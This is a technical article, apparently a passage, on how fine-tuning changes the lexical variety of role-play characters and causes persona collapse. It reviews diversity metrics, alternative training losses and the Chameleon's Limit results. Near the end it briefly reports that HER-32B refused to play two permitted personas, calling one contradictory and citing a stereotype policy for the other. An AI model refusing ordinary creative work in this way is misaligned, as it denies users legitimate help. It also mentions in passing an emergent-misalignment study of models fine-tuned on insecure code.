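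| The same, followed by "Then the fog crossed back, and I took no penny and asked its name." | 25 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

The longer reply contains every word of the shorter one and three more, yet it gets the lower score on both measures.

The same thing happened in *Generating Diverse Personas for User Simulators to Test Interview Dialogue Systems* (2026), where language models played people being interviewed about sweets. In one condition, the developers varied how elaborately these people talked. The average dialogue grew from about 252 words in the baseline to 340, and the number of different words in it rose from 111 to 132. The type-token ratio nevertheless fell from 0.443 to 0.388, which on its own would suggest that the simulated people had become less varied.

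The usual remedy is to compare samples of the same size. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023), a study of training on machine-written text, does this for distinct-2 and distinct-3. Using equal sample sizes matters a great deal for fine-tuned characters because training often changes the length of their replies.

Self-BLEU uses BLEU to measure how much each reply in a set overlaps with the others in words and phrases, then averages the results. A high score means that the replies resemble each other, though some papers subtract the score from 1 so that higher means more varied. The score measures within-character diversity if the set is twenty answers from Hob to one question, and total diversity if it mixes answers from Hob and the bishop.

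A fourth approach compares a reply with what the character has already said in the conversation. In the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report*, the developers split the new reply and all earlier replies into sentences and compare them in pairs. For sentences *a* and *b*, with *G*(*a*) as the set of word pairs in *a*, the overlap is

$$J(a,b) = \frac{|G(a) \cap G(b)|}{|G(a) \cup G(b)|}$$

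For Chinese, the measure uses pairs of written characters instead of pairs of words. Only the largest overlap counts. A reply gets full marks if that overlap is at most 0.4, no marks if it is 0.6 or more, and a score on a sliding scale in between. Suppose Hob has said "The ferry runs every night" and now says "The ferry runs every night, sir". The sentences share four of their five different word pairs, so the overlap is 0.8 and the reply scores zero. If he first says "Nobody crossed after ten" and later "Not a soul came over once the clock struck ten", the sentences share no word pairs and the second reply gets full marks.

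No single score is enough to measure variety of wording. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compared many scores on English texts and recommends reporting Self-BLEU, the repetition of long word sequences, and the compression ratio, which is how much an ordinary compression program shrinks a text by removing redundancy. These three have low correlations with each other, so each adds information. Compression is also much faster to compute than comparing every pair of texts, and it captures much the same information as the slower overlap scores.

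### High scores for bad reasons

These measures all concern wording, so they can miss answers that repeat the same content. In an example from *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025), a model asked for day trips near San Francisco recommends Palm Springs, which is hundreds of miles away, both without a persona and with two different ones. As a public relations manager, it is "thrilled" to recommend the city. As a public relations manager who works with influencers, it recommends the city because influencers love taking photographs there.

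Replies can also be varied because they are out of character. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) tests a system called QuirkyMind that revises its answers over several turns to fit a persona. Unrevised answers had the highest distinct-2, averaging 98.5% for a Llama model, and revision lowered it slightly. The paper calls the extra variety of the simpler versions "spurious". Distinct-1 and distinct-2 scores were above 90%, so they barely separate the versions, but the general point is sound, because a model playing Hob that sometimes talks like a bishop or a customer service agent uses a wider vocabulary than one that always talks like Hob.

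### Why training should keep the corpus's variety

Nothing in the SFT loss favours dull replies. Averaged over a large corpus in which replies follow a distribution *q*, the loss of a model with distribution *p* is

$$-\sum_y q(y) \log p(y) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

Cross-entropy loss is the sum of the corpus's entropy, which training can't change, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the model's distribution equals the corpus's. A model with the lowest possible loss is therefore exactly as varied as its training data.

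Suppose people in the corpus ask Hob a hundred times whether the ferry ran. He answers "She ran" 60 times, "Aye" 30 times and "Every night" 10 times. If each answer counts as a single unit, a model that gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.90. A model that gives "She ran" 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each does better on the 60 common cases but much worse on the other 40. Its average loss is 1.85, because the loss is large when a model gives a very low probability to an answer that Hob actually gives.

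Under this argument, training can still reduce the variety of the starting model. That model may be able to generate dozens of ways for a ferryman to say yes that never appear in the corpus. Training lowers their probabilities, because probabilities must add up to 1 and any gain for the recorded answers leaves less for the rest. Training can also make a repetitive starting model more varied if the corpus is more varied than the model's output.

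### What narrows it in practice

In a real character corpus, each combination of profile, scene and conversation usually occurs once, with one recorded reply. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the target at each position as "one-hot", with a probability of 1 for the recorded token and 0 for every other. If Hob's recorded reply is "Fog crossed, sir", a model that fits that record perfectly gives this reply with certainty. Only similar records elsewhere in the corpus provide evidence that other answers are possible. The corpus can therefore train a model to answer different questions differently, but it contains little direct evidence of how much Hob's answer to any one question should vary.

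Repeated passes through the data make this worse. On the first pass, the model can learn little beyond general patterns. On later passes, it can lower its loss by memorising the replies, which makes it increasingly certain of each token. The Kuaishou developers made two passes, compared with eight for CoSER. Overconfidence learned on training prompts may carry over to new prompts, particularly similar ones.

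The corpus can also be narrow to begin with. A single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote all of the characters' lines in the KuaiRP training data, although the developers varied the messages the characters had to answer. They wrote ten player profiles, with habits such as fragmented sentences, missing punctuation and heavy use of emojis, and inserted instructions telling the simulated player to be uncooperative or change the subject.

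Finally, some of the loss happens after training, when the program picks its tokens. Developers often sample at a low temperature *T*, which replaces each probability *p<sub>i</sub>* with

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At *T* = 1 the probabilities don't change. At *T* = 0.5, the probabilities of Hob's three answers go from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and their entropy falls by a third, from 1.30 bits to 0.86, though the model is the same. Comparisons between two models should therefore use the same temperature, and a developer whose character has become repetitive should check this setting before assuming the corpus is the cause.

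### Measured losses in ordinary fine-tuning

The best evidence that SFT narrows a model's replies comes from general instruction data. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) used LoRA to train compressed versions of six models on Alpaca, a set of instructions with replies generated by an OpenAI model. They tested the models on two sets of prompts, one with short stories to continue and one with short instructions. They sampled several replies to each prompt and measured Self-BLEU from 0 to 100, where lower means more varied.

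| Model | Stories, before | Stories, after | Instructions, before | Instructions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 12B | 11.4 | 22.5 | 12.7 | 44.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 12.3 | 24.5 | 13.9 | 45.0 |
| Pythia 12B | 9.3 | 23.8 | 8.4 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | 22.6 | 12.2 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.9 | 22.3 | 31.5 | 44.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 13.8 | 24.8 | 17.6 | 46.6 |

Overlap rose in eleven of the twelve comparisons, all except Qwen3-8B on stories. On the instructions, it more than tripled for four of the models. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the exception to Qwen's earlier training, because the model kept trying to reason step by step even when the prompt didn't call for it.

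Before training, the six models' scores on stories ranged from 9.3 to 24.9. After they had all trained on the same data, the scores ranged only from 22.3 to 24.8, so the models ended up about equally repetitive. This fits the theory that the corpus and the way it is used largely set the level of variety. If so, Qwen3-8B gained a little variety on stories because it was already more repetitive than this training makes a model.

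A rise in Self-BLEU isn't always worse for the user. Some of the original variety came from models going off topic, and a model judge's scores for coherence, consistency and fluency rose after training in all twelve comparisons, for example from 3.9 to 4.8 out of 5 for Mistral on stories. It is unclear whether replies have to be this similar to be good.

### Training losses that keep more variety

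Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the narrowing to two processes, which they call ignorance and forgetting. In ignorance, the model learns the common patterns in the new data but misses the rare ones. Hob's "Every night" would disappear this way because it makes up only a tenth of his answers. In forgetting, the model loses ways of replying that it had before fine-tuning and that the new data doesn't contain.

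They tested this explanation by changing the loss. To counter ignorance, they used focal loss, which multiplies each token's loss by (1 − *p*)<sup>γ</sup>, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the recorded token. With γ set to 2, a token with a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.01 of its normal loss, while one with a probability of 0.2 contributes 0.64. Raising the probability of Hob's usual answers even further then reduces the loss very little, and rarer answers have more influence on training.

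To counter forgetting, they used a loss called GEM, which they showed is equivalent to computing the ordinary loss on a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. Suppose the recorded token has a probability of 0.8 and one alternative has 0.2. If sharpening squares each probability and rescales, the loss is computed as if the recorded token had a probability of 0.94. The loss therefore becomes small sooner in training, which leaves more probability for the alternative. In theory, a fully trained model would be the same as one trained normally and then sampled at a higher temperature, but fine-tuning stops long before that point, so the two differ in practice.

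Their own loss, TOFU, combines both ideas. These are the averages of their results for the six models:

| Training | Self-BLEU, stories | Self-BLEU, instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 16.1 |
| Ordinary SFT | 23.4 | 43.6 |
| Focal loss | 15.7 | 27.8 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 25.9 |
| TOFU | 12.0 | 20.9 |

Compared with ordinary SFT, TOFU roughly halved the overlap between replies, while the judge's quality scores fell by only 0.1 to 0.3 points out of 5. Much of the narrowing is therefore not needed to get better replies. The methods ranked in largely the same order on a separate test that counts answers with different meanings, so the gain doesn't come only from swapping synonyms. A fifth loss, λ-PR, is another case of very high diversity with poor quality. It brought Self-BLEU on stories down to about 4, but the average quality score fell to 2.8, below that of most of the untrained models.

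Research on mathematical reasoning has reached similar conclusions. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) report in *SED-SFT* that ordinary SFT often makes models concentrate too heavily on particular patterns of response. They add a reward for entropy, but only at selected tokens. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that a uniform reward raised the entropy of the model's predictions but didn't make it more likely to solve a problem at least once in 32 attempts. The paper points out that during SFT the model has no way to find out whether a new continuation is valid or noise, so the paper's own method raises entropy mainly where the model is already unsure.

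Selectivity would matter for characters too. When Hob speaks to the officer, the model should be almost certain of "sir" and much less certain of how the next sentence begins. A loss that raised uncertainty everywhere would make his wording more varied, but some of that variety would be mistakes, such as calling the officer "madam". It is unclear how well these methods would work for role-play, because most lines of dialogue, unlike mathematics problems, have no correct answer.

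### Character training that reduced variety

In *Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Character-Authentic Dialogue Models Learned from Question-Answer Data*, Otsuka, Matsuo and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of building a character from a collection of questions and answers. The methods were prompting with or without examples, SFT, DPO, and DPO combined with retrieval of the character's profile and knowledge. They tested single replies and longer conversations for how closely the replies reproduced the reference answers, how varied they were, how often they contained invented facts, and how authentic the character seemed.

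SFT was good at reproducing the reference answers and avoiding invented facts, but it tended to make replies shorter and simpler, which made them less varied and less authentic to the character. DPO improved style and authenticity, but needed an outside source of facts about the character to avoid inventing them. Combining DPO with retrieval gave the best overall balance, with strong authenticity, consistent facts and reasonably close agreement with the references.

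The strengths and weaknesses of SFT in this comparison probably both come from teaching the model one compact answer to each question. Such answers match the reference well, and a four-word reply has little room for false facts. It also has little room for Hob's fog, his penny or his dislike of officials. DPO only compares two replies, so it pulls the model less directly towards one exact wording. It also ties the model less closely to the recorded facts, which would explain why retrieval helped.

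The loss of variety is harder to interpret when replies also get shorter. Shorter replies raise the type-token ratio and distinct-*n*, so a fall in either would be strong evidence that the wording had become more uniform. A fall in the number of different words, however, could simply result from writing less. Either way, a Hob reduced to a few stock phrases is duller for the user.

### Two results that point the other way

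SFT raised diversity scores in two other experiments on characters. KuaiRP found less repetition across turns after SFT than before it, and Krabbe and Shi found more linguistic diversity in their personality-tuned Qwen models. The disagreement might be due to differences in the model used for comparison, the measure of diversity, or the length of the replies.

The measured effect of fine-tuning on variety depends a good deal on the comparison model. Klypa and Cherednichenko found the largest losses in models whose replies were very varied to begin with, and three of their six models had been trained only to predict ordinary text. Character training usually starts from a finished assistant, which may already be repetitive. KuaiRP started from two sizes of Qwen3, and on general role-play, SFT raised the diversity score of the smaller one from 46.8 to 85.2 and that of the larger one from 80.9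 to 85.2. Klypa and Cherednichenko's six models also started far apart and finished level after training on Alpaca. In the sample scene from *ACTOR* that compares CoSER 8B with an untrained Qwen model, the untrained model was the one that repeated itself. Krabbe and Shi trained Qwen and Ministral on the same data and saw the clear gain only in Qwen, which also suggests that the result depends on the starting model.

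This can't be the whole explanation, because Otsuka and colleagues also compared SFT with prompting. But their corpus was a set of questions with one answer each, which teaches a model to give short answers that vary little. A model has more variety to learn from in KuaiRP's corpus and in Krabbe and Shi's. KuaiRP's has conversations of 5 to 25 turns with ten kinds of player, and most of Krabbe and Shi's data came from forum posts by many different people.

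The measures also compare different replies, which explains much of the apparent conflict. Klypa and Cherednichenko sampled several replies to the same prompt. KuaiRP's score compares each reply with the character's earlier replies in one conversation, where the player has usually said something different each time. Suppose Hob answers every question with some version of "The river keeps her secrets, sir" before training, and training teaches him one fixed, suitable answer to each question. His score on KuaiRP's measure would rise sharply, but his Self-BLEU on any single question could get worse. Both results would be correct, because KuaiRP's measure depends on how well he adapts to what people say, while Self-BLEU depends on how much he varies his replies to the same question.

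Reply length probably matters less for KuaiRP, but it can't be ruled out. The untuned models wrote such long replies that the developers added an instruction limiting their length, which no other model in the comparison had. With this instruction, 97.8% of the larger model's replies fell within the accepted range. After SFT the figure was 81.8%, and the developers noticed that replies grew longer as conversations went on. A longer reply usually contains more sentences, and a single sentence that resembles an earlier one is enough to lower the score, so longer replies should have lowered the trained model's score. But a model told to be brief may use short stock sentences, which easily resemble each other. This seems unlikely to explain the smaller model's gain of 38 points, but it could explain the larger model's gain of 4.

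Message length could have the opposite effect on Krabbe and Shi's result. If fine-tuning on forum posts and everyday chat made Qwen write shorter messages, any simple ratio of different words to total words would rise even if its vocabulary stayed the same.

Repeating one sentence exactly may spoil a conversation more than a general lack of variety, but it has little effect on a diversity score averaged over many replies. The KuaiRP model had a better diversity score, yet after SFT it sometimes copied its own earlier lines word for word. This is one reason the developers later penalised repetition with reinforcement learning.

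These experiments give no reason to expect SFT to make characters in general either more or less repetitive. A repetitive assistant will probably repeat itself less from turn to turn if it is trained on long, varied conversations, but will probably become more uniform if it is trained on one short answer per question. To test this directly, researchers could ask the same character the same question many times before and after training, at the same temperature, and compare samples with equal numbers of words. They could then test long conversations to see whether the character also adapts to what people say.

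### Choosing varied lines without further training

Developers can also get more variety by generating several candidate lines and choosing among them. *TalkMatrix* (Tsutsumi and Jinnai, 2026) did this for board game characters, who speak at fixed moments such as the start, a good move or a defeat. A Qwen model wrote 16 candidate lines in Japanese for each character in each situation. The system then chose one line for each combination so that the whole set worked well together.

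One of its criteria measures within-character diversity across situations. With *x<sub>i,j</sub>* as the line chosen for character *i* in situation *j*, *n* as the number of situations, φ as a vector representing a line's content and *d* as the distance between two vectors, it is

$$S_D = \min_i \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}} \sum_{j<\ell} d\big(\phi(x_{i,j}),\, \phi(x_{i,\ell})\big)$$

This metric averages the distance between the vectors for every pair of a character's lines, then takes the lowest of these averages across characters. An average over all characters could be high even if one character said the same thing at every moment of the game. Because the vectors represent content, a character who says "Well played" in six different ways gets a low score, whereas a count of words would miss the repetition.

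The system balances this variety against three other criteria: how well the lines fit the character, how well they fit the situation, and how much the characters differ from each other. It tries to raise whichever of the four is lowest, so it can't gain variety by giving a character lines that don't suit him. With six characters and six situations, there are 16<sup>36</sup> possible sets of lines. The search starts from random sets and improves them one line at a time.

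On 25 scenarios, a model judge gave the sets of lines the system chose an average of 6.44 out of 10, compared with 5.46 for sets picked at random from the same model's output. Sets in which each line was chosen separately for its fit to the situation averaged only 4.84. The lines that best match a description of the situation may well be the most generic. The comparison favours the system because the judge's instructions listed much the same four qualities that the system optimised. The result shows that the model could already produce better and more balanced sets of lines than it usually gave, but not how much of the gain came from variety within each character.

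This method suits games in which writers prepare the lines in advance. A live chatbot can't choose all of Hob's answers together, because it has to answer each question before the officer asks the next one. It could instead generate several answers to each question and discard any that are too similar to what Hob has already said.

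## Whether different characters stay different

A game studio might want one model to play Hob Tarrant, his niece and a hundred other people in the port. Each character could give varied answers and still behave like all the others. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this problem, called persona collapse, in *The Chameleon's Limit*. In terms of the entropy identity, the mutual information between reply and character falls, whether or not the total entropy of the replies changes.

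### Why scoring one character at a time misses it

The usual test of fidelity shows a judge each character's replies along with that character's profile, then averages the scores:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(p_i, r_i)$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the profile of character *i*, *r<sub>i</sub>* is what the model says as that character, and *f* is the judge's score. Each term involves only one character, so the formula doesn't compare one character's replies with another's.

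Suppose an officer asks three characters, "Who crossed the river after ten?" Hob wants to protect his brother, the innkeeper buys the smuggled brandy, and the niece is afraid of the smugglers. "Couldn't say, sir" suits all three, so a judge who scores each reply separately can give all three full marks. The same answer once is fine, but a model that always gives replies that would suit almost anyone can keep scoring well while its characters all become the same cautious person. A perfect judge with enough questions would catch this, because the profiles sometimes call for different answers. Real judges are less likely to catch it, because a bland reply rarely contradicts a profile.

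A model can improve on such tests even as its characters become more alike. *HER* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters on an expanded version of CoSER's book dialogue. For each reply, the model writes a hidden plan for how to play the character, then the character's thoughts, actions and speech. Reinforcement learning followed SFT. A reward model compared each new reply with one from the SFT version and gave 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie.

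Qwen3-32B scored 15.5 for character fidelity on the CoSER test, 49.8 after SFT and 52.8 after reinforcement learning. Human raters in *MemRole* (2026), which tests role-play on its own set of scenes, gave the final HER model 6.78 out of 10 and Qwen3-32B 5.21. But when Xiao and colleagues had the same HER model play a large population, its personas covered a smaller part of the range of human personalities than Qwen3-32B's did.

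### A population of 1,144 personas

Xiao and colleagues built their personas from 26 attributes, including age, country, occupation, politics, hobbies and medical history. Each persona also had a low, neutral or high level of each of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. They drew 2,000 random combinations and removed 856 that were incomplete or impossible, such as a five-year-old accountant. They kept unusual but possible combinations to see whether a model could play people who don't fit a stereotype.

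Eight models played all 1,144 personas in three tasks. In the Big Five Inventory, a personality questionnaire, the persona rates 44 statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). In the moral task, the persona reads 131 dilemmas and rates on a five-point scale which side is in the wrong. In the third task, the persona introduces itself three times in free text. Xiao and colleagues had human answers only for the questionnaire, from 2,058 people in the United States.

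Four of the models were general assistants and four had role-play training. The role-play models included CoSER 8B (called CoSER-Llama-8B in the study) and HER-32B. Xiao and colleagues trained another, CoSER-Qwen-32B, to approximate HER-32B as it was after supervised fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning.

### Measuring the shape of a population

A persona's 44 answers define a point in a space with 44 dimensions. Personas with similar answers are close together, and a population of personas should spread out roughly as real people do. The study measures three aspects of this spread, because a population can score well on one and poorly on another.

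**Coverage** is how much of the human range the personas reach. Around each person, draw a sphere just large enough to touch the *k*-th nearest other person. Coverage is the share of these spheres that contain at least one persona. With *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h<sub>N</sub>* as the people, *r<sub>k</sub>*(*h<sub>j</sub>*) as the radius of each sphere and *d*(*x*, *G*) as the distance from *x* to the nearest persona in the set *G*, it is

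$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[d(h_j, G) \le r_k(h_j)\right]$$

The human group necessarily scores 1.00 because each person's nearest neighbour is at least as close as their *k*-th nearest. A new sample of people would score somewhat lower.

**The Hopkins statistic** detects clustering. It compares *m* personas *g*<sub>1</sub> to *g<sub>m</sub>* with *m* points *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z<sub>m</sub>* placed at random in the region that the personas occupy:

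$$H = \frac{\sum_t d(z_t, G)}{\sum_t d(z_t, G) + \sum_t d(g_t, G)}$$

For a persona, *d* is the distance to the nearest other persona. If the personas form tight groups, this distance is small, while a random point usually lands in the empty space between groups, far from any persona. If the average distance is 1 for personas and 3 for random points, *H* is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. A value near 0.5 means the personas are scattered as if at random, and a value near 0 means they are evenly spaced, like points on a grid.

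**Local dimensionality** estimates in how many independent ways neighbouring personas differ. A thin line of personas could wind through most of the human spheres and get high coverage, even though everyone on it varied in only one way. With *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r<sub>k</sub>* as the distances from a persona to its *k* nearest neighbours, the estimate is

$$\text{LID} = -\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{r_\ell}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

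On a line, doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours within it. In ten dimensions, it multiplies the number by 1,024, so nearly all the neighbours are at almost the same distance. The formula gives a dimension of about 1 for three neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4, and about 13 for three at distances of 3.6, 3.8 and 4.

Two other measures compare the answers with the assigned traits. Fidelity is the rank correlation between personas' assigned levels of a trait and their questionnaire scores for it. The trait gap is Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average scores of "high" and "low" personas divided by the typical spread within those groups.

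For the self-introductions, Xiao and colleagues counted seven features, including length, hedging words and first-person pronouns. They then computed the intra-class correlation, which is the share of the variation in a feature that comes from differences between personas:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{MS_b - MS_w}{MS_b + (k-1)\,MS_w}$$

*MS<sub>b</sub>* is the mean square between personas, *MS<sub>w</sub>* is the mean square among one persona's own texts, and *k* is the number of texts per persona, which is three here. The result is close to 1 if each persona always writes in its own way, and close to 0 if two texts by Hob differ as much as a text by Hob and a text by the bishop.

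### What changed after character training

The study allows two comparisons between role-play models and their starting models. The "options used" row in this table gives the effective number of answers on the five-point scale, which ranges from 1 if every persona gives the same answer to a question to 5 if all five answers are equally common.

| | People | Llama 3.1 8B | CoSER-Llama-8B | Qwen3-32B | CoSER-Qwen-32B | HER-32B |
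|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Clustering (Hopkins) | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Local dimensionality | 14.4 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Options used | 3.69 | 3.36 | 1.36 | 3.23 | 2.35 | 3.58 |
| Fidelity to assigned traits | – | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Trait gap | – | 7.8 | 4.1 | 13.7 | 9.6 | 11.0 |
| Intra-class correlation | – | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

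Training Llama on CoSER's dialogue cut coverage by two thirds and made the personas cluster tightly. Supervised fine-tuning had the same but much smaller effect on the Qwen models. Xiao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on characters reduces the variety of personas rather than increasing it.

The figures for HER-32B are harder to describe as narrowing. Its coverage was the lowest of the three Qwen models, but its clustering, dimensionality and use of the answer scale were closer than Qwen3-32B's to the values measured for people. Its personas were more varied than Qwen3-32B's, but more of that variety was unlike the variety found among people. Reinforcement learning may not have caused the differences between HER-32B and CoSER-Qwen-32B, because HER-32B wasn't trained from CoSER-Qwen-32B, which is only a stand-in for its middle stage, and the two models learned from different versions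 of the book dialogue.

The general assistants did not match the human population either. Qwen3-4B had the highest coverage of all eight models, at 0.80, but a local dimensionality of only 7.3. As Xiao and colleagues raised the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, coverage grew slowly and stayed far below the human level. Turning off Qwen3-32B's step-by-step reasoning left its coverage at 0.64.

Low coverage could partly reflect the choice of personas. Random combinations of attributes from many countries needn't resemble a sample of Americans, so even a model that played every persona perfectly might leave some human spheres empty. The choice of personas can't explain the changes after training, because every model played the same ones. In a separate check, Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the profiles of the 2,058 real participants, and its answers still formed separate clusters, while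 the participants' own answers were evenly spread.

### Exaggerated differences

A model can collapse its personas into a few types and also exaggerate the differences between those types. Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 had a trait gap of more than 6. Xiao and colleagues note that personality research counts a gap of 2 as "huge", and conclude that the most faithful models produce the most polarised populations.

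That comparison is too harsh, because the usual guidelines for *d* come from comparing groups such as men and women, whereas here the groups are defined by the trait itself. If a trait follows a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds of the population differ by a *d* of about 4.1. A gap of 7.8 or 13.7 is still far too large. Either the "high" and "low" personas are too far apart, or personas with the same level are too much alike, or both. This resembles caricature, except that the exaggeration appears in a whole group at once.

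CoSER-Llama-8B's gap of 4.1 is about right by the same standard, but not because its personas resemble people. A model that answered very close to 3.5 for every extravert and very close to 2.5 for every introvert would also have a large *d*, even though the groups were only one point apart.

### Lost characters or poor survey-taking?

CoSER-Llama-8B answered "3" to 83.7% of the questionnaire items and 1 or 5 to the rest. With answers like these, the characters' scores will cluster even if the characters differ. The model may have lost the differences between characters or just the ability to express them on a five-point scale.

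There is good evidence that much of the drop comes from the questionnaire. Even with so many neutral answers, the model's fidelity to the assigned traits was 0.80, so it must have given its occasional 1s and 5s largely to the right personas. With three equally common trait levels and these answers, the average scores of "high" and "low" personas could hardly differ by more than one point, but the order was mostly correct.

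CoSER 8B also did better than its starting model when it could answer in its own words. Wang and colleagues tested both models with InCharacter, a set of personality interviews for fictional characters. After training, accuracy on the same five traits rose from 65.0% to 75.8%, and the share of characters with all five traits right rose from 15.6% to 21.9%. A model that gave every character the same personality would have trouble improving on this test, because the right answers differ between characters. The improvement fits the results in *ACTOR*, where CoSER 8B did worse than untuned Llama on multiple-choice questions but better in open scenes.

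CoSER-Llama-8B also gave the most varied answers on the moral task. It is unclear how much of that variety comes from the characters and how much is chance, because the study doesn't report repeated answers from the same persona on this task. The model used 4.27 of the five options, compared with 2.99 for the untuned Llama, and had the highest local dimensionality, at 45.3. A model that answered at random would score even higher on both measures. In every model, the persona's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in moral answers.

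The moral task is also a weak test of whether characters differ. Personas are instructed to be impartial observers, which could reasonably lead a conservative and a socialist to put their own views aside. Qwen3-4B used an effective 1.2 options on these dilemmas, and all its personas gave exactly the same answer on 17 of the 131. A real population would vary more, but the instruction may partly explain the uniformity.

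The self-introductions are better evidence that some differences were lost, because they require no rating scale. Intra-class correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.28 in the Llama pair and from 0.34 to 0.23 between Qwen3-32B and CoSER-Qwen-32B. One opening pattern appeared in 20.5% of CoSER-Llama-8B's introductions, compared with 2.9% of Llama's. Qwen3-32B stated the persona's politics in 73% of its introductions and social class in 37%, but CoSER-Qwen-32B did so in only 18% and 8%.

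Length accounts for some of this. Qwen3-32B's introductions averaged 6.0 paragraph breaks, compared with 1.3 for CoSER-Qwen-32B's. Shorter texts have less room for politics and social class, and their word counts are noisier, which lowers the intra-class correlation even if the characters are just as distinct. Length is a weaker explanation for HER-32B. Its introductions averaged 4.8 breaks and stated almost as many attributes as Qwen3-32B's, but its intra-class correlation was 0.22.

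A low intra-class correlation can also come from more variety within each persona. If the variation between personas stays at 1 while the variation within them rises from 2 to 2.6, the correlation falls from 0.33 to 0.28. A high correlation isn't always good, either. Qwen3-4B's personas differed reliably and had the highest correlation, at 0.51, but this was partly because the model filled in much the same rigid template for each one.

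CoSER-Llama-8B's coverage fell from 0.47 to 0.16, probably more because of how the model fills in questionnaires than because its characters became more alike. The smaller losses in the other comparisons may reflect some real narrowing in the range of characters, but they aren't enough to establish it.

Two controls from *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) would help settle the matter. The models in that study were fine-tuned on insecure computer code instead of character dialogue, but they also answered questionnaires in the role of many personas. One control checked that a model could still give a requested number. It showed the model a table that matched letters with the numbers 0 to 5 and asked for the number beside one letter. GPT-4o answered all 300 of these questions correctly before and after training, so changes in its questionnaire answers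 couldn't come from a general failure to follow the response format. CoSER-Llama-8B might fail such a test by answering "3" regardless of the table.

They also put each question to each persona ten times, to separate the differences between personas from the variation in each persona's own answers. After training on insecure code, the differences between personas' average answers grew by 70% on average across four models, while the stability of repeated answers fell by 75%. A bigger difference between characters can come from cruder, more extreme answers, so it is not always an improvement.

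### Ordinary people and fictional characters

Xiao and colleagues' personas are more like survey respondents than characters in a story. Their profiles list facts and trait levels, but have no scenes, catchphrases or particular way of talking. A model that confuses two accountants of similar age may easily distinguish Hob from a bishop, but a game with forty dockworkers would pose much the same problem as these personas.

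In *PersonaWeaver*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2026) studied invented characters in ten settings, half of them fantastical, using three general models that had not been fine-tuned on characters. For each model and each method of writing profiles, they created 1,000 characters and asked each one to respond to ten moral statements and ten conversational questions.

Characters based on profiles from two existing methods had different jobs, homes and hobbies but behaved alike. They overwhelmingly agreed with conventional moral norms and usually answered questions directly, as an assistant would. When Qraitem and colleagues asked the model to write profiles with more diverse values and ways of interacting, the profiles included behaviour more often. But GPT-4o's characters, for example, were still mostly compassionate, loyal and dutiful.

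Qraitem and colleagues then gave each character one of eight moral positions and one of eight ways of reacting to questions, such as refusing, deflecting or teasing. The characters' answers became much more varied. The test measures almost the same behaviour that the profiles prescribe, so the result mainly shows that the models can follow such directions. It also suggests that some apparent collapse occurs because profiles leave out how a character behaves. If Hob's profile gives only his age, his job and the name of his river, without a line such as "distrusts officials", the model has no guidance on how he treats a customs officer and may fall back on an assistant's manners.

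Some models refuse to play unusual characters, which can make a cast less varied. HER-32B refused to introduce one of Xiao and colleagues' personas, an accountant with no formal education, high neuroticism and low agreeableness, on the grounds that the profile was contradictory. It also refused a persona with an intellectual disability, citing a policy against stereotypes.

### Keeping characters apart during training

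MiniMax, the company behind the companion apps Talkie and Xingye, described its role-play model, MiniMax-M2-her, in a January 2026 article. The company warns that characters will "homogenize" if a model learns only the average of its users' many invented worlds. This matters commercially because even niche characters keep loyal users, who value the oddities that an average would lose.

MiniMax tries to prevent this partly through its training data. It fine-tunes several expert models on texts in different styles, then has them play both the characters and the users in synthetic conversations. This should make one teacher model's phrasing less likely to appear in every character's lines. The company also uses what it calls dispersion sampling to stop common story types from dominating the data, and adds world and plot details to sparse profiles.

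The next stage is preference training on user signals, such as requests for a new reply. The company reports that this stage overfits quickly, often by the second pass through the data, and that the main risk is a loss of entropy. It therefore stops training when diversity drops. The article doesn't say how diversity is measured. If it is the total variety of all replies, it could stay high while Hob and the bishop grow more alike.

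MiniMax is describing its own product and gives no results for the separate measures, so readers can't tell which of them work. Its benchmark ranks MiniMax-M2-her first overall and fifth on story quality, the category that includes repetitive phrasing and plots. The benchmark scores each conversation separately, so it can't detect persona collapse.

Xiao and colleagues' results for the same model are mixed. On the questionnaire, its personas weren't clustered and had a local dimensionality of 22.3, but their coverage was only 0.06 and their fidelity to the assigned traits 0.41. Nearly random answers would produce a similar pattern. Its self-introductions were the most complex of any model's but had the lowest intra-class correlation (0.17), meaning that one persona's three texts differed almost as much as texts by different personas.

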